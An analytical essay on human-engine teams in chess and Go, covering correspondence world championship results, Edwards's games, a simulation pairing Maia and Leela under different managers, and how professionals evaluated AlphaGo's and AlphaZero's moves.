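Correspondence players often describe a tournament result as wins minus losses. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship final, played from 1965 to 1968, with +12, three points ahead of the field. No later champion in the table below came close to that result.

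The figures come from ICCF's *World Championship 12 Final*, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*, and from the table of the 32nd final that Edwards printed with his magazine article. The last column counts games involving at least one of the top three finishers.

| Final | Years | Champion | Champion's wins minus losses | Decisive games involving the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
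| 12th | 1984–1991 | Grigory Sanakoev | +7 | 23 of 39 (59%) |
| 24th | 2009–2011 | Marjan Šemrl | +6 | 16 of 45 (36%) |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | Aleksandr Dronov | +3 | 7 of 45 (16%) |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | Jon Edwards | +2 | 6 of 45 (13%) |

Even these counts overstate how many games players won by playing well, because they include games that opponents lost by withdrawing or running out of time. In the 23rd final, Jannis Serafim lost 12 of his 16 games by default, according to the table that Chess Daily News reprinted.

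Defaults and slips account for most of the decisive games in the 32nd final. Its 17 players played 136 games, of which 17 were decisive, and Steffen Bock lost 13 of those. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) concluded that he seemed to have forfeited nearly all his games, because they ended abruptly in satisfactory positions. A poster in the US Chess thread checked a couple of them with Stockfish and found the final positions even. Neither source confirms that Bock withdrew, but that seems the best explanation.

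That leaves four decisive games among the 120 that the other 16 players played against one another. In one, Edwards beat Miroslav Michalek, and Edwards says that one of his wins came from a clerical error. The Spectator wrote that the opponent must have entered the wrong move. It found only one ordinary decisive game in the 120, Sergey Osipov's win against Thomas Schwetlick, and did not explain the other two. So better play decided at most three of the 120 games, and perhaps only one.

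Michalek's slip also decided the title. Edwards, Osipov, Michel Lecroq and Horácio Neto all finished with 9 points out of 16 and two wins, and each had beaten Bock. The tie-break adds the full scores of the opponents a player has beaten to half the scores of those he has drawn with. Edwards's other win was against Michalek, who finished with 8 points, while his three rivals' other wins were against players who finished with 7½. Edwards therefore won the tie-break by 68.25 to 68. Without the slip, Edwards would have finished half a point behind all three.

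The finalists' ratings were poor predictors of their results. Murat Akdag had the highest rating, 2574, and Stefan Ulbig the lowest, 2416. For a gap of that size, the Elo formula predicts that the higher-rated player will score 71 per cent. Akdag and Ulbig drew with each other, and each beat Bock and drew all his other games.

Draws are nearly as common well below this level. By July 2024, the results of eight of the 13 entrants in ICCF's *WS/MN/B/74*, an event for players rated around 2300, included only one decisive game. Relyea recalled another tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game. A second poster, apparently looking at the same event, found that the loser had blundered a piece in a roughly equal position.

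By the next world championship final, the 33rd, players expected nearly every game to be drawn. In November 2023 a forum member counted 55 finished games, all draws. Another predicted that there might be only one win, because a player would miscopy the engine's move. Williamson (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, added that a withdrawal could also produce a win. Williamson was playing in a European final where one man had let his time run out in most of his games. The world championship final ended in 2025 with ten joint champions.

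Its only decisive games reportedly followed the death of one of the players. The ten-way tie is consistent with that report but does not prove it. If ten players each receive a win against the same opponent and every other game is drawn, all ten finish with the same score and the same tie-break. Similarly, in the 32nd final, seven players beat Bock, drew all their other games and finished with the same score and tie-break.

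ICCF has tried to reward winning. The tables suggest that by the 32nd final it was breaking ties by number of wins before applying the older tie-break. Michalek, with one win, ranked above two players who had the same score and a better tie-break but no wins. The rules of the Rittner team tournament also limit each player to one draw offer every ten moves. In 2023, after the 33rd final had begun, ICCF's congress in Amsterdam considered a new tie-break, which Edwards hoped would encourage more competitive chess.

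More radical ideas would change what counts as a win. In the thread *Centaur vs Unassisted Engine*, the correspondence player Kaan suggested in 2021 that the side with more material at the end of a drawn game might get the credit. The engine developer Larry Kaufman replied that everything would then depend on the relative value of bishops and knights. If they counted the same and Black won ties in material, Black would be a huge favourite, because White can rarely win a whole pawn against good play. If a bishop counted for more, White might become the favourite by forcing Black to give up a bishop for a knight.

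### What Edwards thinks the human adds

Edwards calls engines "tactical monsters and positional masters" and does not claim to calculate better than they do, but he thinks they are poor at long-term planning when the pawns are fixed in place, especially just after the opening. He says that in those positions he supplied the plan and used the engine to check it.

His game against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas shows how this worked a few years ago. After Black's 20th move, they had reached a position from a 2014 opening book, which gave castling as White's only continuation. This led to an ending in which White would be a pawn up and each side would have a queen and a bishop, with the bishops on opposite colours. The engines of the time favoured White, but according to Edwards the ending was a dead draw because Black could blockade the dark squares, where White's bishop could never go.

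Edwards instead moved a rook to b5 (21.Rb5), offering to exchange rooks. The exchange left White with a pawn on the b-file that no black pawn could stop. Black won back the pawn he was about to lose, so material stayed level. The players exchanged queens ten moves later, leaving each side with a rook and a bishop. Edwards judged this ending winning, and he won it on move 77. He argues that the engines had compared a line that kept an extra pawn with one that didn't, and could not search far enough to determine which ending was won.

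A game Edwards played in 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, is easier to check. On move 12 Edwards made a bishop move that appears to lose a knight. He says engines rated the move poorly for days. When he entered the next few moves by hand, up to a bishop sacrifice on move 16, they rated White as winning. Edwards had written a book about that type of sacrifice and knew to look for it. Lobanov saw the danger two moves after the bishop move and avoided the sacrifice, but still lost.

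The Lobanov game is better evidence of useful human judgment. The human proposed a move for a stated reason, and the engine confirmed it once directed where to search. Anyone can repeat the experiment, so no one has to trust Edwards's understanding of the position. In the Cruzado Dueñas game, the claim that the engines were wrong rests mostly on Edwards's own account and the fact that he won, but Cruzado Dueñas could have gone wrong later, during the 56 moves after 21.Rb5. Edwards acknowledges how unreliable such impressions can be. When he checked his cherished older games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

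However, Edwards dates both games to before neural networks transformed the strongest engines, which happened to Stockfish in 2020. He writes that "everything has changed" since then, and his main example from the new period is a game he did not win.

### The game against Osipov

Edwards played White against Osipov in the 32nd final. He chose an unfashionable opening, hoping to reach a fixed pawn structure in which he could manoeuvre for a long time. He had it by move 29, and then wanted to provoke Black into advancing a pawn from b6 to b3. He believed that with the pawn on b3 he could move his king to safety, line up both rooks on the g-file and break through on that side of the board.

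He had to do this within the limit set by the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. For 37 moves, from move 34 to move 70, neither side captured anything or moved a pawn. Edwards shuffled his pieces, looking for an arrangement that would make Black's pawn move attractive or necessary. Osipov advanced the pawn one square on move 71.

Edwards ran his engines for five days or more on every move of this sequence. He says they gave more than a dozen moves the same evaluation each time and did not find the plan, though they helped him work out where each piece belonged. He thought he could force the next pawn advance too, but only by taking more than fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. He tried a different breakthrough, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

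If Edwards's plan needed more moves than the rules allow, it was not a winning plan. The engines had rated a dozen moves as equally good, and those ratings may have been correct, since all of the moves may have led to a draw. So although Edwards had a reason to prefer one shuffle to another and the engine ratings gave none, the game may not show a human finding a win that the engines could not. Osipov's pawn advance restarted the count towards fifty, but he still held the game, so it is unclear whether the advance hurt him.

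One could easily test Edwards's judgment further by setting up the position he was aiming for, with the black pawn on b3, and letting a strong engine play both sides many times. If White usually won, Edwards had understood something about the position that his engines could not show him at the time. The experiment would not show that White could have forced the pawn to b3. Edwards does not report running this experiment.

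### What the wins in the final show

None of Edwards's long-term plans won him a game in the final. One of his two wins came from a misentered move and the other from an opponent who seems to have stopped playing, and he admits to "considerable fortune". His best argument is that he had to qualify for the final, through years of rounds in which he beat opponents who were playing seriously. The two qualifying wins he presents come from events that started in 2014 and 2016, so they too belong to the earlier period.

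The one ordinary win that The Spectator found is not good evidence for human planning either. Edwards says Schwetlick "defended sub-optimally" with Black, meaning he chose an inferior opening. Elsewhere, Edwards warns players that their favourite openings from ordinary chess lose games against engine-assisted opponents. If that is why Schwetlick lost, the decisive human contribution was his poor choice of opening. A correspondence win can come from the winner improving on the engine or from the loser doing worse than the engine would have done, and the result looks the same.

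Edwards denies that he won because he had the best computers, but he also says that sanctions had kept Russian players from getting high-performance machines. He says this was the main reason they did badly in the Correspondence Olympiad and part of the reason he beat Lobanov so easily. If so, better equipment partly explains the win that is his best example of human insight. The disadvantage seems to have mattered less at the top, where Osipov finished level with Edwards on points and three of the ten joint champions of the 33rd final are Russian. A better machine may help little once a player has one that is good enough to hold a draw.

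### The draw ceiling

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play well, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no player, however strong, can win a game unless the opponent makes a mistake large enough to lose. Let e be the share of games in which the opponent makes such a mistake. A flawless player who punishes every one of them, and draws the rest, scores

½ + e/2.

Suppose a person who copies an engine's moves makes a losing mistake in two games out of every hundred. The best possible partnership of human and engine would win two games and draw 98 against that person, scoring 51 points out of 100. By the Elo formula, a score of 51 per cent corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.51/0.49), or about 7 points. A reader who saw only the ratings would conclude that the human made almost no difference, even though the partnership won every winnable game.

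The ceiling used to be much higher. In the 2007 freestyle final, 38 per cent of games were decisive. If one side had made all the losing mistakes, the other would have scored 69 per cent, a gap of about 140 rating points. Stronger engines have since lowered the ceiling without necessarily changing anything about the humans. When e is zero, a brilliant human, an idle one and an unattended engine all score exactly 50 per cent. The shrinking gap between good and bad centaurs, or between centaurs and engines, therefore does not show by itself whether human judgment has become useless or is still there.

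Chance makes small differences even harder to see. A player who wins 2 per cent of games against engine-copiers and never loses would still draw all 16 games of a final against them about 72 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁶), finishing with the same result as somebody who contributed nothing.

Longer matches are a slow way to show which side is stronger. If two equally strong sides play two decisive games, a given side will win both a quarter of the time. It would take five wins and no losses to bring that probability down to about 3 per cent. If one game in fifty is decisive, five decisive games require about 250 games. At 16 games per final, a finalist would need 16 finals, or more than 30 years. A player could enter more events, but the engines would change in the meantime.

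ICCF results therefore provide very little evidence on the question people want to use them to answer, which is whether a player could have recognised a bad move if the engine had proposed one. They do show that many people can use engines well enough to avoid losing.

### An expert against a novice with the same machine

A controlled match could isolate the human's contribution. Both sides would have the same engine version, computer, databases, tablebases and number of days per move. An expert correspondence player would run one side and could analyse however they liked. A novice would run the other, letting the engine search for a fixed time and playing its first choice. Any lasting difference in results would come from the way the expert worked.

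The organisers would have to reduce the number of draws. The Top Chess Engine Championship, a competition between programs, does this by starting games from risky, unbalanced opening positions, according to The Spectator. A centaur match could do the same, with expert and novice each playing both sides of every opening. More games would then be decisive, and a difference in skill would have more chance to affect the score. But such a match would not test the choice of opening, which Morrow considered the most important part of modern correspondence chess.

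It would also help to include a script as a third operator. The script would make the engine examine many alternatives at every move, as a diligent human would, but without understanding chess. If the script did as well as the expert, the expert's advantage came from making the engine search more widely. If the expert did better, it would be fair to credit the expert with some judgment about which lines deserved attention.

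No one seems to have run a match of this kind. Edwards says that people who claim they could draw with correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop should "prove it", but he does not describe anyone who tried. A match begun in 2007 is suggestive but tested something different. Morrow and about 20 others, all using engines, beat the former world champion Gert Jan Timmerman, who was also using engines. The team divided the analysis among its members and kept choosing the moves that looked hardest to answer. It had both more people and more computers than Timmerman, and a single game cannot show which of the two mattered.

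The nearest trial was a single game in February 2021. Kaan played White with several engines to consult, against a forum member who relayed the moves of an engine playing alone. Kaan believed that his computer was slower, and he was splitting its time between engines, but his opponent's engine had no tablebases. Kaan offered a draw on move 16. His opponent provisionally accepted but was willing to continue, and Kaan decided to play on a little, mainly to see how large an advantage White could keep. He did not expect to win. He wrote that with neural-network engines, it had become almost impossible to steer the game into positions that computers handle badly.

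Mike Babigian, another member of the forum, had expected a draw. He predicted that an unassisted engine with good hardware and tablebases would draw a very high share of its games even against correspondence world champions. In his view, the champions get their few wins by using enormous computing power to find rare opening lines that engines misjudge, then keeping those lines secret until an opponent plays into one. Babigian could run a hundred processor cores on a single opening variation, and could add another hundred if he wanted.

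He also saw a problem with scoring such a match. An expert who finds one line that the engine misjudges could win every game by repeating it. His proposed rule would forbid repeats of a won game or make the engine vary its openings. Under that rule, an expert who knew only one such line would win once in several hundred games.

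## Simulated teams of a human-like player and an engine

A simulation can be closer to a controlled match than correspondence results are, because researchers can change one part of the team between sets of games and keep the rest fixed. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired an engine with a network that imitates human players, and varied the method of choosing between their moves. The study had no human participants.

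### The players and the managers

The human-like player is Maia, a neural network introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020). Maia has nine versions, each trained on Lichess games to predict the next move of a human in a different rating band. It does not search ahead, because searching made its predictions worse. Shoresh and Loewenstein used the strongest version, Maia 1900, which predicted at most 52.9 per cent of human moves, compared with at most 46 per cent for Leela and 41 per cent for Stockfish. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) places a Lichess rating of 1900 at the 83rd percentile of the site's players, so Maia 1900 represents a good amateur, well below a master.

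The human-like player's partner was Leela, which learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Leela played without search here, which made it much weaker than usual, and Shoresh and Loewenstein adjusted its strength by choosing stronger or weaker networks. The team's opponent was Stockfish, limited to a shallow search.

If Maia and Leela choose the same move, the team plays it. If they disagree, a third program, the manager, picks one of the two moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein think of a human centaur as doing two jobs, proposing moves and deciding whose proposal to trust. They give the first job to Maia and the second to the manager, so they can change one without changing the other.

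The expert manager, one of three compared, is a strong version of Stockfish that evaluates both moves and picks the one with the higher score.

The trained manager is a network that receives the position but not the two proposed moves. Nobody taught it the rules of chess. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed in a training game, the experimenters ran the rest of the game twice, once from each player's move, with the current version of the manager making the later choices. They trained the next version on the results and repeated the process, so the manager learned which player's move to choose in which kind of position.

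The oracle simulates the rest of the game after each of the two moves, against an exact copy of the opponent and with the better team member playing for the team. It then picks the move that led to the better result. No real player could do this, because it requires knowing how the opponent will reply to every move. The oracle is meant to show how much a team could gain by choosing better between the same two players' moves. A more thorough oracle would also simulate every later choice between the players, so this one gives only a lower bound on the possible gain.

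### The evenly matched team

In the first experiment, Leela was slightly weaker than Maia. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish 11 at a search depth of one, starting from each of 500 opening positions once with each colour. The table uses the Elo formula to convert each score into a rating difference from Maia.

| Who chooses the moves | Average score | Elo relative to Maia |
|---|---|---|
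| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −36 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | 0 |
| Expert manager, depth 1 | 0.4775 | +55 |
| Expert manager, best result at any depth | 0.501 | +71 |
| Trained manager | 0.5435 | +101 |
| Oracle | 0.799 | +311 |

All three managers produced synergy, meaning the team scored higher than its better member. Mixing two styles of play was not enough. When Shoresh and Loewenstein chose between the moves at random, the team's score fell between Maia's and Leela's.

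The oracle doubled Maia's score. The trained manager achieved about 36 per cent of that improvement, and the expert about 25 per cent.

The trained manager's lead over the expert is less certain than the other differences. The paper reports it as statistically significant, with a Z-score (the lead divided by its standard error) of 2.95. But if we treat both scores as independent results from 1,000 games, the lead over the best expert team is only about two standard errors. The evidence that both managers beat Maia alone is much stronger.

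### Why a much stronger player added so little

The expert, searching to a depth of 15, would score 0.942 against the same opponent if it played alone, but as a manager it never raised the team's score above 0.501. The deeper searches make an engine a far stronger player, yet they added only about 0.02 to the team's score.

Part of the shortfall arose because the expert could play only moves that Maia or Leela had proposed, and sometimes both moves were bad. The oracle worked under the same restriction and still scored 0.799, so the restriction cannot explain all of it.

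Shoresh and Loewenstein's main explanation is that the expert evaluates each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. But Maia and Leela play most of the remaining moves, and they may not find the follow-up that made the move good. Shoresh and Loewenstein call this the "curse of knowledge", experts' tendency to overestimate what less expert people will manage.

Suppose one player proposes a sacrifice that wins if the team then finds four difficult moves and loses otherwise, while the other proposes a quiet move with an expected score of 60 per cent. The expert picks the sacrifice because it would find all four moves itself. But if the team finds each difficult move 80 per cent of the time, it finds all four only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), so the quiet move would have been better. The Stockfish and Lichess scales for engine evaluations differ for much the same reason.

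Hamade and colleagues found more direct support for this explanation in a different kind of team chess. Each side paired a strong program with a copy of Maia that imitated players rated 1100, and a coin toss before every move decided which of them made it. One side's strong program was Leela, and the other's looked two half-moves ahead, using models of the other three players to predict what they might do. The second side scored 66.5 per cent, though its strong program scored only 14 per cent against Leela in ordinary chess.

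The program's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, but its weak partner's moves were much better than those of Leela's weak partner. Its partner's moves gave up an average of 3.4 percentage points of winning probability each, compared with 4.2 for Leela's partner. Some of this difference came from traps that the program set for Leela's partner. Knowing how the weaker players would behave helped more in these games than greater playing strength.

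The trained manager had a similar advantage over the expert, since it had learned from its training games what happened when Maia and Leela played on. Those games were against the same opponent as in the test, so it may also have learned something about that opponent. The expert had no such preparation. The experiment does not separate knowledge of the team from knowledge of the opponent, so it is unclear how much the trained manager gained from each.

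The explanation also applies only to a series of connected decisions. Shoresh and Loewenstein point out that such an expert would be the best possible manager if there were only one decision to make.

### What the trained manager had learned

The trained manager seems to have learned some chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked at its attention scores, which show how heavily the network weights each square. It gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to attacked pieces than to others. It did not give extra weight to the moves that Maia or Leela would choose, so there was no sign that it predicted and compared their moves as an expert would. However, attention scores are indirect evidence and can't show how much chess the network learned.

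The experimenters also looked for a pattern in its choices that a chess player would recognise. When it chose Maia, the team was ahead by an average of 5.5 points of material, counting a pawn as one point, compared with one point when it chose Leela. It also tended to choose Maia later in the game and when the opponent had fewer legal moves. Maia may have been better at finishing off opponents who were already losing, but the differences were weak and the paper reports no test of this.

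No simple rule reproduced the manager's choices. A large network given only 15 features, such as material and the number of legal moves, learned to imitate the manager well enough for the team to score 0.47. But when Shoresh and Loewenstein trained a simpler model, which could only add up the features with fixed weights, it chose the same player every time.

Centaur players had said they knew when to distrust their engines, and the trained manager shows that a program can learn this sort of knowledge from results alone. But the knowledge may be hard to put into words or pass on.

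Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a centaur needs some knowledge of chess, though not more than the other members of the team, and that a person with none would probably fail. This is compatible with Krakowski and colleagues' finding that chess ratings did not predict centaur results, since all the rated players in that study knew the game.

### Uneven teams

In the next experiments, Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela. They strengthened the opponent too, so that Leela alone always scored close to 50 per cent. Maia was now the weaker member of the team, so synergy meant scoring higher than Leela alone.

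At the smallest of the three gaps, both the expert and the trained manager still produced synergy, but this time the expert did better. The paper does not explain this reversal. At the two larger gaps, neither produced any synergy. A manager that always chose Leela would have a synergy of exactly zero, so the two managers gained nothing by sometimes choosing Maia with these stronger partners.

The oracle still produced synergy at every gap, though less than before, and it rarely chose Maia's move. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker player's useful contributions are limited to a few very important decisions. A manager must pick these decisions out from many disagreements in which Leela's move is at least as good, and a manager that learns from results has few examples of them.

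The inference is plausible, but the oracle's choices are imperfect evidence for it. Leela, as the stronger player, finished all the simulated games, and it may have followed up its own moves better than Maia's. Shoresh and Loewenstein acknowledge that this could have biased the oracle towards Leela. The oracle may therefore have missed some of Maia's good moves.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result mathematically. In its model, a human with AI help can outperform both the human alone and the AI alone, but only up to a certain level of AI capability. Beyond that level, it is better to leave the human out.

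The paper defines the three levels by network and search depth instead of by rating, so it is hard to tell how large the gap in strength could be with synergy still present. Even the strongest Leela was about as strong as Stockfish 14 at a depth of 10, and correspondence players run Stockfish for days to reach far greater depths. The usable managers therefore stopped producing synergy well before the partner was as strong as the engines people now use.

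### When overriding stops paying

A calculation shows how a judge who improves one engine's play can worsen a stronger engine's play. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. Suppose a judge chooses between a human's move and an engine's move whenever they differ. The judge overrides the engine 80 per cent of the time when the human's move is better, and 10 per cent of the time when the engine's move is better.

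If the human's move is better in 20 of 100 disagreements, the judge makes 16 correct overrides and 8 wrong ones, so the team plays the better move 8 more times than if it had always followed the engine. If the engine improves until the human's move is better in only 5 of the 100, the same judge makes 4 correct overrides and an average of 9.5 wrong ones, a net loss of 5.5. The judge is as perceptive as before but has fewer engine errors to catch and more good engine moves to reject by mistake.

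In general, let q be the share of disagreements in which the human's move is better, h the share of these in which the judge overrides, and f the share of the others in which the judge overrides. The net gain per disagreement is

q × h − (1 − q) × f.

Setting this to zero gives the break-even rate:

q = f / (h + f) = 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 11%.

This judge should stop overriding the engine if the human's move is better in fewer than about 11 per cent of disagreements. This is the earlier condition for yes-or-no questions, rearranged to show how often the human has to be right.

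The calculation counts every disagreement equally, although some moves matter far more than others. At a rate of 5 per cent, the judge would still help the team if a correct override gained, on average, at least 2.4 times as much as a wrong one lost (9.5 divided by 4). If Shoresh and Loewenstein are right that the weaker player's best contributions are rare but important, a judge who intervened only in those cases could help the team even when the engine is very strong.

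Two recent experiments with real people, outside chess, suggest that useful contributions are hard to recognise even when they are common. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with an AI model on questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions. The overall accuracies imply that the reverse happened on roughly 28 per cent, so the people were right in about a quarter of the cases where only one side was. That is well above 11 per cent, and the judge in the illustration would have added about 4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The method used in the experiment, which chose between the answers according to how confident each side was, added 0.4 points. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

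People and AI were more evenly matched in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which covered 3,957 questions related to AI safety. The AI was right on 65.3 per cent of them and small groups of people on 62.5 per cent. Always choosing a correct answer when either side had one would have scored 78 per cent. The study tested automatic rules for choosing between the two sides' answers, across 260 combinations of datasets and confidence measures. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen with hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of whichever side was better on its own. A person who could examine both answers might have chosen better.

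### What the simulation leaves out

Maia moves immediately and fails to predict almost half of the moves people make. The human in a real centaur team can spend minutes or days on a decision, and may be much stronger than the amateurs Maia imitates. Shoresh and Loewenstein checked Maia's style in 10,000 disagreements with Leela and found some typical human habits, such as a preference for captures and checks, but not the expected reluctance to move pieces backwards. A repeat of the experiment could use Maia-3, a newer network described in *Chessformer* (2026), but it also imitates people who play without an engine.

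The players in the simulation also cannot discuss anything. The manager has to choose one of two proposed moves. It cannot have Leela search a particular line further, as freestyle players did with their engines, or combine the players' ideas into a third move. The trained manager cannot even see the proposed moves. Real teams might therefore do better than these managers, particularly when they have plenty of time.

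They might also do worse, because a person who has seen the engine's move may no longer think independently. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, people working without help correctly answered 36.7 per cent of the questions that one AI model got wrong, while those who first saw that model's three most likely answers correctly answered 20.6 per cent. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. This problem does not affect Maia, because it is never given Leela's choice.

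The oracle's results need the most caution because it has advance access to the opponent's exact replies. It may choose an objectively bad move because this opponent answers it badly. Such a move counts towards the team's synergy, but no human overseer could have recognised it as good by understanding the position. This also applies to the uneven teams, so the oracle's continued success there does not prove that a good amateur understands things that a much stronger engine misses.

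Replacing Maia with an equally strong program that does not imitate humans, and giving the new team the same oracle, could test whether the synergy depends on Maia's human-like play. If the synergy were just as large, it would come from having a second move to try against a known opponent, not from anything specifically human. Shoresh and Loewenstein do not report such a comparison.

Their trained managers were also specific to one pair of players and one opponent. Hamade and colleagues tested what happens when a program's model of its partner is only approximately right. They replaced the standard weak partner with models of 23 individual Lichess players, while the strong program still planned with a generic Maia of similar rating. The strong program's median score against Leela's team fell from 66.5 to 53.3 per cent. A manager trained with one person and one engine might lose much of its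 value when either of them changes.

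## How Go and chess professionals judge superhuman moves

Go and chess professionals can explain why they prefer one move to another, which the managers in the simulations never had to do. They have spent years examining moves by programs that would beat them almost every time. Many of their best-known verdicts came after the program had won, when a strange move is easy to admire. Their opinions during the game are a better test of their judgment.

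### Move 37

In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo left a group of its stones in the lower half of the board and played a black stone just beneath a lone white one, in a largely open area on the right. Metz (2016), in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go*, wrote that the move might have made sense in another situation but didn't seem to connect with what had come before. Lee was out of the room. When he returned, he thought for nearly 15 minutes before replying.

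One commentator called AlphaGo's move very strange, and his colleague thought it was a mistake. Google Arts & Culture describes a commentator checking his screens for an error and saying, "I think we're seeing an original move". By then he had accepted that AlphaGo had played the move, but he had not said whether it was good.

Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and had then advised its developers. He said that he also found the move odd at first, but that after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. He called it beautiful. Fan was judging the position itself, and he gave at least the outline of a reason. But his judgment became public only after AlphaGo had won the game, whereas the recording of the broadcast shows when the commentators had their doubts. Fan also had months of experience with the program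 that the commentators lacked.

Praise was widespread after the game. According to the Future of Life Institute, Lee said that he had never felt he was leading and that AlphaGo had played a near-perfect game. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, relayed commentators' view that some of the moves were beautiful. By then, the people praising the game had seen what the stone did in the rest of it and knew who had won, so nobody can now separate the two influences on their judgment. A commenter in the forum thread *what was so great about move 37* argues that people had no clear idea of what creativity in Go meant, and applied the word to whatever AlphaGo had done once Lee had lost.

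The move was unusual for a human. Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo, explained in an interview with Haikara that one of its neural networks had learned to imitate expert players' choices. DeepMind reported that this network put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand. But this figure doesn't show whether the move was good, since most moves that experts never play are bad.

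The fifth game of the match included another early move that puzzled people. Google's summary, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), says that it "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move". During the game, Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake by missing a standard tactical sequence. The commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, and AlphaGo eventually won after 280 moves. It won four of the five games, so winning a particular game is weak evidence that any one of its moves was good. To check a move properly, someone would have to compare it with the alternatives in the same position, preferably using a stronger program.

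Before the match against Lee, professionals had also studied AlphaGo's games against Fan and found errors, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Yet its style did not identify it as the program, according to a Go player whom Scientific American interviewed about the same games, who said that "you couldn't tell which was which". The professionals may well have been right about the errors, and Lee expected to win comfortably. But AlphaGo improved a great deal in the five months between the two matches, so even a correct assessment of the earlier version was a poor guide to the one Lee played.

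### Consultation and pair Go at Wuzhen

In May 2017, DeepMind arranged a game in Wuzhen, China, in which the professionals Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang played as a team against AlphaGo. They could discuss every move and catch one another's oversights, but they had no program to help them, and they lost. Lee Sedol's win in 2016 remains the only human victory in AlphaGo's 74 official games, according to Wikipedia.

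Five people who fail to find better moves than AlphaGo might still notice when it plays a bad one, but the result of the game doesn't show whether they did. A record of their discussion would be more useful, especially if it included their judgment of each AlphaGo move as it was played. Researchers could then compare those judgments with a later program's evaluations.

In the other game, Gu Li and AlphaGo played against Lian Xiao and AlphaGo. Partners alternated moves, and Lian's side won. Since both sides had the same program, the result doesn't show whether either pair was stronger than AlphaGo alone. Neither human could veto the program's moves, so the pairs were not centaurs. Each player had to continue plans he might not have understood, and AlphaGo had to continue from his moves. Hamade and colleagues studied the same difficulty in chess experiments, where a strong program did better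 when it allowed for what its weaker partner would do next.

### How a professional examines a strange move

Superhuman Go programs became available in 2017, and chess players had already had strong engines for years, so professionals no longer had to wait for exhibition matches. The English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman describes his habits in *Hand versus chip* (Speelman, 2025). When he watches a game online, he turns the engine on for about a second to get an evaluation. If he is "feeling strong", he turns it off and tries to work out the reason for the evaluation himself. He also directs the engine to the moves he thinks the players are considering, because he expects to identify those better than the engine can.

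At the 2025 Sinquefield Cup, for example, Wesley So beat the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju. Speelman, a strong grandmaster, wondered about a line in which Black lets White's bishop capture in the corner, where a pawn stops it from defending White's king, and then moves his queen to h3. The line seemed "extremely natural" to him, but the engine almost instantly found a brilliant reply that gave White a significant advantage.

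The same exchange works in the other direction when the engine makes the strange move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) includes a position that shows each step. AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5. The grandmaster who faced the position in the experiment had put it on e3, a natural way to bring out a piece and control the centre.

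The player first checks how much higher the engine rates its move than the obvious alternative. A tiny difference may not need an explanation. If the difference is large, the player tries the reply that seems to refute the strange move. Here Black can attack the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3 anyway. White loses no time with this detour, even though it looks pointless, because Black has also used a move. The result is the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

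The next step is to follow the engine's line until that difference matters. Four moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points and those two pieces together are worth six, so a player who stopped there would think White had blundered. But AlphaZero evaluated the position as better for White, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable.

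A person can state this reason and test it. If the player puts the pawn back on its original square and repeats the sacrifice, White is lost, as the explanation predicts.

This procedure depends on the engine giving its best replies, and the player still relies on the engine's evaluation at the end of each line. An adviser who wanted to mislead the player could choose which lines to show. But the procedure breaks the claim that a move is better into smaller claims, some of which a professional can judge without the engine.

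### Accepting a verdict and understanding it

A player can accept that a move is good without knowing why. After AlphaZero's first chess results appeared in December 2017, the grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen said he had always wondered what it would be like if a superior species landed and showed people how it played chess, and that now he knew. AlphaZero's results were good evidence of its superiority, and he could accept that without having to explain any particular move.

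In *Game Changer* (2019), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan tried to explain AlphaZero's play by describing plans that recurred in its games, such as advancing a pawn on the edge of the board. These explanations are useful beyond the original games because other players can look for the same plans in new positions. Schut and colleagues object that this approach interprets AlphaZero's play through human ideas and may miss whatever those ideas leave out.

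There is evidence that human chess concepts overlap a good deal with what AlphaZero's network represents. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), co-written by the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, includes an expert's analysis of how AlphaZero's style changed during training. It also tested whether familiar chess concepts could be predicted from the activity inside the network. Many of them could, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. A grandmaster who explains one of its moves in terms of king safety may therefore be describing something the network does represent. Even so, the grandmaster would not know from this how much weight king safety carried in a given position, or what outweighed it.

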